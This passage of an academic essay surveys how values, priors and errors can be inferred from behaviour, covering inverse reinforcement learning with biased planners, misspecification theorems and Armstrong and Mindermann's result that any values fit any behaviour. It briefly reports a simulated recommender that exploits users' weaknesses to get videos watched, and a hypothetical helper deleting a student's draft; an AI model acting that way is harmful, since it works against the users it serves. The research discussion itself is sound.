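In the smoker's case, one more observation is enough. Suppose the agent can also commit itself nine steps ahead. The difference between 0.60 and 0.91 means that it would choose smoking about 42% of the time. If *b* is the pleasure and *c* the cost, the observer now has two equations:

*b* − *c*/2 = 1

*b*/10 − *c*/11 = −0.309

The only solution is a pleasure of 6 and a cost of 10.

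Skalse and Abate give an example in which the agent's behaviour shows that it has changed its mind. Buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a utility of 30. Before joining, an agent that discounts like the smoker values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it joins. Once it has joined, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. It has paid for a membership that gives it nothing, unless it values being a member for its own sake.

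Even with the right numbers, we can say that smoking is "really" worth −4 to the agent only if we count its discounting as an error. Someone could reply that the agent just cares more about the present, and that smoking is worth +1 to it at the moment of choice. The agent's change of mind doesn't show which attitude is right, just as Joe's regret at the mirror didn't. We make a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as an error, when we treat the discounting as a flaw in the planner and not as part of what the agent values. We can't derive that assumption from observation alone.

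### Temptation, ignorance and the long way round

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares many possible agents, each with its own utility function, beliefs, discount rate and level of noise. Some don't discount, and those that do are either *naive*, meaning they don't foresee changing their minds, or *sophisticated*, meaning they do. The program calculates how likely each possible agent would be to act as the observed agent did, and updates the probability of each accordingly.

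They illustrate this with a map of a small neighbourhood that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a donut store, and ends up eating there. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. So either she behaves very randomly, or she is naive and values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation, like a gambler who asks a casino to bar her. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

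In another example, an agent goes to a donut store twice and takes Beth's route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this agent prefers the café. A version without discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason the same way. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and resisting it as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw a single route without background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest. In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred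 a preference for the café.

The last result is close to the program's 0.59 but also to an even split, so it is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café despite the donut trips. As with judgements about true selves, some subjects may have favoured the café because they themselves thought vegetarian food was better. Evans and colleagues wanted to find a better standard than human judgement for testing such programs.

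Their method combines two readings of the ideal. For beliefs, it uses the ideal as a standard, and it attributes to Beth the false belief that the noodle shop is open if that best explains her route. For values, it comes closer to treating the ideal as something the agent already has. Alice has a consistent set of values that favours the café, but her discounting keeps her from acting on it. This resembles the economists' rational agent inside a psychological shell, though here the observer has to describe the shell precisely enough to predict Alice's route. Her values are ideal only in being consistent, and if she had valued the donuts more, the program would have inferred that instead.

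### Goals behind failed plans

Some mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which an agent wants one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. The agent uses its key on the first door between it and the gem, then gets stuck at a second locked door. It should have collected two more keys before opening the first door.

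Most people would still say that the agent wanted that gem. Inference with the noisy-rationality model often leads to a different conclusion, because the model assumes that the agent has already worked out the value of every possible position. Opening the first door is worthless to an agent that wants the gem and knows it will get stuck, so under this model, opening it is evidence that the agent wants something else.

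Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead modelled an agent that plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten routes, six of which involved backtracking or failure. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new model's inferences (1 would be perfect agreement) and at 0.51 with those of the noisy-rationality model.

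The researchers also tested the program on routes and block towers produced by five people whose goals they knew. Three-quarters of the way through each attempt, the program's leading guess was right 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building task, which had five. This is better evidence than agreement with observers, because observers can all make the same mistake.

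*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of error. An agent can slip while carrying out a good plan, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place, and it can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. In one example, an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" produces "paer". Observers recognised the misspelling at once, but the noisy-rationality model favoured "reap" as the intended word, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

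They analysed the judgements of 18 people in the maze and 27 in the word task, which correlated with their full model at 0.87 and 0.86. The simpler model still did well on word-building plans that went wrong for only a move or two, presumably because such errors look like random slips. Participants were better at recognising goals than at explaining errors. When asked about mistakes afterwards, they noticed 81% of them in the maze and 70% in the word task, but correctly identified a slip of action only 20% of the time.

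More recent work has extended these methods to more realistic tasks. The early models chose from a short list of goals, while *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes goals as small computer programs, which can express an unlimited range of aims for a robot to imitate. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 60 people inferred goals and actions from how building blocks were handled. Their judgements correlated at 0.88 with those of the paper's model, higher than with any alternative tested.

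In all these cases, the agent has the goal it fails to achieve, so "it wanted the gem" is literally true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the more ambitious hope that machines will help people achieve the ideals they most value, "rather than those we appear to be acting towards". The maze experiments only partly support this hope. An agent that gets stuck behind a door was at least heading for the gem, whereas someone who never acts on her ideals gives an observer no such evidence of them.

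### Learning the errors instead of assuming them

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily an observer can attribute the wrong error to someone. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

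Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the errors from data. They simulated agents moving around random grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The agents were perfect, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind was simulated with and without random noise. They then used a neural network that can imitate planning to infer the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. To score the result, they planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plans earned.

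| What the program assumed about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| It is perfect | 67.0% |
| It is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Nothing specific, but 7,000 of the demonstrations came with known rewards | 89.5% |
| It is close to perfect, with the details learned from data | 86.4% |
| Nothing at all | 2.6% |

Learning the errors therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only if the program started with some assumption about the agent. An agent that tries to minimise some reward behaves exactly like one that tries to maximise its opposite, and without further assumptions a program can't tell them apart. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already proved a much more general result of this kind. One possible starting assumption is that the agent is close to perfect, which again uses the ideal as a standard.

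The researchers were cautious about their success because the neural network was an imprecise planner. With perfect agents, an exact planning method earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the two learning methods earned only about 87%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the errors. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact method earned less than 9% with some of the noisy agents and averaged 71.9% over all twelve, below both learning methods. But every agent was simulated, and real people may plan quite differently from one task to the next.

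An observer who knows what errors a person makes can learn more about her values than if she were rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with rewards on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her optimism can infer her preference.

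### When the model of error is wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of human error, so it matters how much an imperfect one distorts the values inferred from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an observer with the wrong model would still rank all possible policies correctly. They found that an observer who assumes noisy rationality will do so only if the model's sole error is in β, the parameter for how noisy the choices are. If the observer assumes perfect choice, the model has to be exactly right.

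In the smoker example, if an observer who understands the discounting assumes a β of 2 when it is really 1, the two equations give a pleasure of 3 and a harm of 5. Both are half the true figures, so the observer's advice will still be right. If the observer instead has the correct β but thinks the agent discounts half as steeply, dividing by 1 plus half the delay, the same choices imply a pleasure of 8.2 and a harm of 10.8. Smoking still looks bad overall. But if a new filter removed a third of the harm, the observer would value smoking at 8.2 − 7.2 = +1 and recommend it, though its true value would be 6 − 6.7, or about −0.7.

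In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they agreed about the worst case. For any set of recorded choices from a continuous range, they could construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but has very different values. This agent is unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions, and real people have no reason to behave that way.

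They then proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the inferred values is at most a fixed multiple of the average error in the model of behaviour. Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as the reward for something rises, further increases in that reward never make it more attractive again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy the condition, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

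Their experiments fit the theory. In simulations of agents that overestimated their control over events, undervalued the future or were still learning the task, small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inferred values. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed expert play might mistake the crash site for the target. The model's estimate of the target improved steadily as the researchers made the model more like the actual players.

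These results are encouraging for people who build models of human error, but they are narrower than they might seem. The only unknown value in Lunar Lander was the horizontal position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that, given the correct model of behaviour, only one set of values fits the data. The smoker's choices at the moment of temptation fit more than one, even for an observer who knows exactly how the agent discounts.

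### More detailed models of people

Since 2025, researchers have built more of human psychology into their models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers what drivers fail to notice. The researchers simulated drivers with 215 different combinations of attention biases in real traffic scenes, and their program reliably recovered the biases, but they had not yet tested it on human drivers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays the same, since someone who is still learning what works will make choices today that she wouldn't make next week.

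Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model a person as having one set of values but looking further ahead in some situations than in others. They tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of actions in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Its estimates of how far ahead people looked also correlated with their self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

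This is progress in predicting what people do, but less clearly in finding out what they value. The rewards Kim and colleagues inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, and most of the improvement seems to have come from describing the planner better.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) uses a simulation to show that a system can predict people's behaviour well and still leave them worse off. The simulated system recommends one video a day from a thousand. Each user has five preferences, for things like genre and characters, and five weaknesses, for things like cliffhangers. A system that knew all ten and tried only to get its videos watched to the end succeeded about 77% of the time, but left users an average of 2.4 units of value worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose whatever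 best matched users' preferences succeeded only 46% of the time but left them about 3 units better off. Gorman and Armstrong could calculate these gains and losses because they had decided in advance which five features were preferences and which were weaknesses. They could not have worked this out from the users' viewing records.

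## What behaviour alone can show

Even from a complete record of what users watched, Gorman and Armstrong could not have worked out which features to count as preferences and which as weaknesses. An observer who knew everything an agent does, and would do in any other situation, would have the same problem. She could predict the agent perfectly but might not be able to tell whether it has flawed attitudes and applies them well or has ideal attitudes and applies them badly, because both can produce exactly the same behaviour.

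### Trading a prior for values

The doctor's prescriptions after a positive test fit both a biased prior with ordinary values and the correct prior with unusual values. This is an example of a general result. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with a prior p and a utility function u. Let p\* be the ideal prior, and suppose it gives some probability to every state of the world that p does. Now imagine a second agent who has the ideal prior, and whose utility for an outcome x in a state s is

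u\*(x, s) = u(x, s) × p(s) / p\*(s).

The second agent multiplies this by p\*(s) to work out an expected utility. The p\*(s) cancels and leaves p(s) × u(x, s), which is the first agent's figure. This holds in every state, so every act has the same expected utility for both agents and they always choose alike. Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the second agent can have any prior that doesn't rule out a state the first agent thinks possible.

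The biased doctor gives a new patient a 2/7 chance of being ill, while the ideal prior is 1%. To make up the difference, a doctor with the ideal prior has to multiply the value of whatever happens to an ill patient by 28.6, and the value of whatever happens to a healthy one by 0.72. The first number is 39.6 times the second, so the doctor with unusual values cares 39.6 times as much about treating the ill as we assumed.

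Giving both doctors the same evidence doesn't make their choices differ. When a doctor conditionalizes, she multiplies her credences in the remaining possibilities by a single factor. This factor may differ between the two doctors, but that only multiplies all of one doctor's expected utilities by a constant. After a positive test, every treatment has about 3.3 times as much expected utility for the doctor with the ideal prior as for the biased one, so they still rank the treatments in the same order.

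The result even covers evidence about how common the disease is, though it then requires much stranger values. A doctor who prescribes less after seeing a table of prevalences need not have had a biased prior. Suppose she had been prescribing as though she were 99% sure that the disease was common, while an ideal agent would have been 99% sure that it was rare. We can still credit her with the ideal prior if she cares 9,801 times as much about patients in a world where the disease is common as in one where it is rare. Before seeing the table, she prescribes for the unlikely world because it matters so much to her. The table rules that world out, and from then on she prescribes as anyone else would. Everything she does is consistent with this interpretation, although Williams's theory rules it out as unreasonable, just as it rules out the idea that Karl cares only about worlds that stop at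 the horizon.

### What a bet assumes

We could try to find the doctor's prior by offering her bets. Suppose she will pay up to about $29 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next patient has the disease. If a dollar is worth as much to her when the patient is ill as when he or she is healthy, her credence must be about 29%. Under this assumption, which decision theorists call *state-independent utility*, her bets determine her prior, and her prescriptions then determine how much she values treating the ill.

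Without the assumption, she could have a credence of 1% and value a dollar 39.6 times as much when the patient is ill. That is hard to believe of a doctor, but people often need money more in some circumstances than in others. A farmer who doesn't expect a drought may still pay a high price for a ticket that pays out in one, because she would need the money if her crops failed.

Baccelli describes another example, from Mark Schervish and colleagues, that involves two currencies. Suppose a trader is equally happy to win $100 if a certain event happens or $100 if it doesn't. If dollars have a constant value for her, she must think the event is 50% likely. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the event happens and only half a euro if it doesn't. If euros have a constant value for her instead, the $100 is worth twice as much to her if the event happens, so she must think the event is half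 as likely as its alternative, with a probability of 1/3. Her choices don't show which currency has the constant value.

Two of Savage's axioms for rational preference seem to require state-independent utility. But the two agents we began with have exactly the same preferences, so if one satisfies the axioms, so does the other. Assuming state-independent utility lets us pick out a single prior, but we can't confirm that assumption by watching what people choose.

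To get around this problem, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also use the preferences a person would have if the states had hypothetical probabilities. For example, we could ask the doctor what she would prescribe if half her patients were ill. She would accept harms up to the size of the benefit if she had ordinary values, and up to 39.6 times that size if she had the unusual ones. This separates the two explanations, but it relies on what she says about an imaginary case, and she may find it hard to put aside what she really believes.

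Behaviour can reveal more about agents who influence which state occurs. Suppose a free vaccine would halve a patient's chance of having the disease, so the biased doctor thinks it would reduce the chance from 2/7 to 1/7. The doctor with the ideal prior could keep the same values as before and still match the biased doctor's choices only if the chance of illness after vaccination were 0.5% and the chance of health were 119%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the two doctors would disagree about some combinations of vaccines and treatments.

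Baccelli, building on work by Jacques Drèze, proves a general version of this result that also covers some agents who don't maximise expected utility. One such agent has several priors and judges each act by whichever prior makes it look worst, so it uses different probabilities for different acts, as the doctor does when she can vaccinate. But the proof assumes that an outcome's value doesn't depend on which combination of act and state produces it, and choices can't confirm that assumption either. The original problem remains for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no influence over the states. Such an agent is harder to interpret than some less orthodox ones, much as the rational person beside the hole reveals less about her preferences than the overoptimistic one.

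### Any values fit any behaviour

So far, we have assumed that the doctor chooses well, so we could attribute the ideal prior to her only by also attributing strange values to her. If we drop this assumption, we can attribute both the ideal prior and the ideal values to an agent.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person as a planner P and a reward function R, which together produce a policy π. A pair (P, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if P(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so has nothing more to learn by watching.

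Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove it, they choose a planner P that ignores the reward function R and always produces the observed policy π, so P(R) = π for every R. The same proof works if the planner also takes a prior as input. The gambler's behaviour is therefore compatible with her having correct beliefs about roulette, putting her children's home first, and having a planner that turns these attitudes into staking the rent. It is equally compatible with her wanting to ruin her family.

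This matters to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by *regret*, the reward a policy loses compared with the best one available. They cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. If all reward functions fit the observations, the helper can't rule out that reward function.

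### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores what the person wants seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations of the same data (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann make this preference precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

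| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

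The proof has three steps:

1. From any compatible pair, we can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. We can build each of the absurd pairs from the policy by adding a few lines of code.
3. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

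A fourth pair is more troubling because it looks less contrived. The first account is a sensible one in which the gambler loves her children and sometimes fails them. The second reverses the sign of every reward and gives her a planner that treats each reward as though its sign were reversed. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, but in the second account she wants to harm her children and mostly fails. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the two accounts are about equally complex.

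These proofs apply to any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch an argument that taking running time into account wouldn't help. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone wouldn't help either, because each of the absurd pairs has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could construct new ones by using the first pair in some situations and the second in others.

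Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A sensible account has to describe each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in Allais's puzzle were rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to work out someone's values from their behaviour.

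These arguments suggest that a sensible account is complicated, but behaviour is complicated too. If the gambler's brain works by planning towards goals, the shortest program for her behaviour might consist of a sensible planner and a sensible reward function. The three absurd pairs would then need that program plus a few extra lines. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit, so 20 extra digits would make an absurd pair about a million times less probable. Simplicity could therefore favour the sensible account over those three pairs. It would still be a poor guide to whether the gambler loves her children or wants to harm them, because a program that minimises reward need not be longer than one that maximises it.

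The answer can also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible account is "0" and every other account takes pages. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. We could instead choose a language in which ordinary human psychology is easy to describe, but we would then be relying on our existing opinion of which accounts are sensible as well as on simplicity.

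Similar reasoning doesn't undermine physics. A bare list of past events fits the data as well as any law of nature does, but physicists have a good reason to prefer a law, because the list doesn't predict the next experiment. We can't choose between accounts of the gambler in this way, because every compatible pair makes the same predictions about what she would do in every situation.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

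People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they haven't learned from observation. The experiments of Shah and colleagues fit this conclusion, since their program recovered almost nothing when they gave it no assumptions about the planner.

What the gambler says cannot settle which account is right without such assumptions, because speech is also behaviour. She may say in the morning that she regrets the bet and that her children come first, but the planner that ignores her rewards produces those words as well as the bet. To treat her remorse as evidence of her values, we have to assume that people's expressions of regret are usually accurate. The essay *Normative assumptions* discusses this assumption and warns against simply trusting what people say about themselves, since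 they can be biased or dishonest. If we asked other people which statements to trust, we would be relying on their honesty and freedom from bias.

The same essay imagines three versions of an experiment on what people will pay for a product. In the first, they hear an irrelevant number beforehand. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them. In the third, the seller does the same, but the participants have been told that the exchange, including what they decide to pay, will be broadcast to the world. If the amount they offer changes equally in all three versions, the essay counts the first change as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. These verdicts depend on the view that people care about being insulted in public and don't care about random numbers, since the change in behaviour is the same size each time.

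Even standard proofs of irrationality depend on views of this kind. Suppose a woman prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, and will pay a dollar each time to swap what she has for what she prefers. After three swaps, she has what she started with and is three dollars poorer. Economists call this a money pump and usually treat it as a clear sign of irrationality. But a reader commenting on the essay points out that she might enjoy swapping and be paying for the enjoyment.

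Gorman and Armstrong give examples of the assumptions a machine might need. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this isn't a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than matters of taste when the two conflict. They think a full list would be too complicated to write out, and that programmers may add such assumptions without noticing, for example when they correct "obvious" errors.

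Assumptions like these let us reach a definite conclusion about the gambler. If we assume that regret is accurate and that moral values take priority, we will probably conclude that she puts her children's home first. If we instead assume that people want what they choose in the heat of the moment, we will conclude that she puts winning first. The first set of assumptions may be better than the second, but not because of her behaviour.

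### People who break the rules of choice

If a person chooses inconsistently, it may be unclear whether she has any credences for an observer to find. Decision theorists usually derive credences and utilities from preferences using a *representation theorem*, which shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with some credences and utilities. One typical axiom is that if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she also prefers *a* to *c*.

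Frank Ramsey described a way to infer a person's credences from her preferences in 1926. Suppose a woman's utilities for a good, a middling and a bad prize are 100, 30 and 0. She is indifferent between getting the middling prize for certain and a bet that gives her the good prize if it rains and the bad one if it doesn't. If she maximises expected utility, her credence in rain must be 30%. A representation theorem shows only that we can describe her as having this credence. To conclude that she really has it, we also need a theory of what credences are, such as interpretationism.

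Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, ask whether an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a woman called Karla could use such a theorem to work out what she believes. They argue that every existing theorem leaves her beliefs undetermined, doesn't apply to real people, or requires information the interpreter can't get.

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't always settle which of two things she thinks is more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who would welcome the news that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, or the same news about Copenhagen. Suppose one interpretation gives the London news a credence of 20% and a utility of 10, and the Copenhagen news a credence of 30% and a utility of 2. Another gives them credences of 40% and 36%, with utilities of 5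 and 1.67. For each piece of news, credence times utility is the same in both interpretations, and if we adjust the rest of Karla's attitudes to match, both fit all the same preferences. But she thinks the Copenhagen news is more likely in the first interpretation, and the London news more likely in the second. The problem disappears if there is no limit to how much Karla can want things, but it would be odd if only people with limitless desires could have definite beliefs.

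Savage's theorem is harder to apply to Karla because it assumes more about her preferences. It requires her to have preferences among all conceivable acts, including some that lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough. But if Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she still has to consider an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. She could have no opinion about such impossible acts and still have beliefs.

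Other theorems rely on facts that the interpreter can't observe. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things a person is more confident in, but these are part of what the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. We can find out whether Karla prefers chicken with white wine to beef with beer by offering her both. But no choice of dinner would show whether she would rather learn that *if* there is chicken there will be white wine, or that *if* there is beef there will be beer.

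Hattiangadi and Stefánsson allow that someone might find a better theorem, though they think the prospects are bleak. Their argument threatens Davidson's approach more directly than Lewis's, if Elliott is right that Lewis didn't rely on representation theorems. Lewis could also use charity to choose between interpretations that fit Karla's preferences equally well. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that to apply his version of charity, the interpreter must already know Karla's evidence and her priors. An interpreter who may assume that her priors were reasonable is in a better position, but that assumption doesn't come from her behaviour.

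### Credences without consistent preferences

People who choose Gambles 1 and 4 in Allais's puzzle violate Savage's axioms, so his theorem assigns them no credences. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, finds this implausible, since they presumably use their credences to decide that those gambles are better. People also make plainer mistakes. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, one lottery gave a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12, and another gave an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. Most people chose the second, though for any given amount, the first gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

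Neth shows that we can still work out a person's credences even if only her simplest bets are consistent. Suppose we offer Alice a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the bet on rain, we conclude she thinks rain is more likely than heads. To get a more exact figure, we can use the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, provided she thinks they are equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of these results, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 29.98% and 30.08%. With more tosses, we can make the range as narrow as we like.

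This requires Alice's preferences among simple bets to follow a few rules. For example, which event she prefers to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize, and she must never prefer a chance of the better prize to getting it for certain. Neth admits that someone who enjoys gambling might break the second rule, and that a monk indifferent to everything would reveal nothing. But the rules apply only to bets with two possible prizes, so Alice's other preferences can be as irrational as we like.

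Neth's method can therefore reveal a credence that a person has but fails to use. Suppose an urn contains red, yellow and black marbles. Alice would rather win a dollar for drawing red than a dollar for drawing black, so she must think red is more likely. We then offer her a choice between two more complicated bets. Both pay two dollars for yellow, but one also pays a dollar for red and the other a dollar for black. Given her own credences, she should choose the bet that includes red. If she chooses the other, we can say she knew better, at least in the sense that her choice between the simple bets had already shown the credence she needed.

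If our doctor bet on the patients in the waiting room as though 1% of them had the disease, but prescribed as though 29% did, that would be the best behavioural evidence that she has the ideal prior and fails to use it at work. But she might instead be using that prior correctly and care unusually little about harming healthy patients. And if she also bet as though 29% had the disease, Neth's method would assign her a prior of 29%, however bad that prior is.

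The method also assumes that a prize is worth the same to Alice whichever event she bets on. A doctor who had the ideal prior, but valued money 39.6 times as much when her patient was ill, would make the same simple bets as the biased doctor, so Neth's method would also give her a prior of 29%. Neth distinguishes two views of credences. If bets only measure a person's credences, the 29% could be wrong, and this doctor might have the ideal prior after all. If having a credence just is having certain preferences between bets, the 29% can't be wrong, and neither doctor has the ideal prior.

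If credences and values are more than patterns of choice, we can always attribute ideal ones to a flawed agent without contradicting anything she does, because we can explain her behaviour by giving her strange values or a bad planner. But we can defend many other attributions in the same way, including a prior of 50% for the doctor and a wish to ruin her family for the gambler. These attributions all predict the observed behaviour equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 and our prior odds stay the same. No amount of watching the gambler will make us more confident that she secretly holds the right values, unless we add assumptions about what people are like or find other kinds of evidence, such as how her brain produces her choices.

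## What an agent's inner workings can show

Two doctors who would make the same choices in every possible situation can still have brains that work differently. If something in one brain amounts to a prior of 1% and something in the other amounts to a prior of 29%, we might discover this difference by examining their brains, though we could never discover it from their behavior. But first we need to know what makes a state of a brain or a computer program amount to a prior.

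### One cause behind many successes

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test for unspoken knowledge of a language. Wright (1986) explains and criticises the test in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 possible sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

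One speaker might learn all 100 sentences separately, while another learns what each word means and combines the meanings. Both understand the same sentences in the same way. Evans located the difference in what causes their understanding. The first speaker has 100 separate inner states, one for each sentence. The second has 20, one for each word. The states for a sentence's two words together explain how she understands it, and each state helps explain how she understands ten sentences.

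We could tell which speaker she is from how she learns and forgets. If she has heard only *Fa* and *Gb* but immediately understands *Fb*, she has probably learned the words separately. If an injury then makes her forget *a*, she will lose at once all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the phrasebook speaker could lose any one of them alone. This partly answers Quine's question about the two grammars.

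The same test works for a prior. Suppose 1% of a doctor's patients are ill. She gives that figure when she teaches, and her orders for test kits and her bets about the waiting room fit it, but she prescribes as though the figure were 29%. Then she has a small stroke. Her teaching, orders and bets all go wrong together, but her prescriptions don't change. A single state seems to have been behind her teaching, orders and bets, and it played no part in her prescriptions. Before the stroke, her behaviour could also be explained by supposing that she used the correct prior when prescribing but cared very little about harming healthy people. If that had been true, losing the prior should have changed her prescriptions too. So facts about mechanism can sometimes decide between explanations that behaviour leaves open, and here they favour the view that she had the ideal prior but didn't use it when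 prescribing.

The test works only if she has used the prior somewhere. Otherwise, there would have been no successes to explain and nothing for the stroke to take away. We would then have to rely on something like Lewis's comparison with the defective calculator and identify her state by what it does in other people.

Evans also thought that a state could pass his test without being a belief. A rat that has been sick after eating something will avoid it, and we may casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief can keep the food from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants, while the rat's state only makes it avoid the food. Evans thought that a speaker's state for the word *a* was more like the rat's, because it only helps her understand sentences.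 He called this *tacit knowledge* to distinguish it from belief. By this standard, the doctor's 1% counts as a belief because she can use it for teaching, ordering and betting, but it would not count if it only ever made her hesitate before signing a prescription.

Wright asks why we should describe such states in terms of meaning. We could list what each of the 100 sentences means, then add that a single brain state is involved in understanding all ten that contain *a*. That would record the same causes without mentioning that the state relates to John. Similarly, we could report that one state lay behind the doctor's teaching, orders and bets without calling it a credence. We can use Evans's test to find how many states there are, but we need a further principle to decide what to call them.

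Wright would rather study speakers as we might study homing pigeons. We would first work out a program that would get a bird home, then try to discover how its brain carries out that program. The parts of the program need not match brain states one to one. If he is right, a doctor's prior could be spread so widely through her brain that no injury would remove it without removing anything else, and she could have it without passing Evans's test.

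### Two ways to explain an order of noodles

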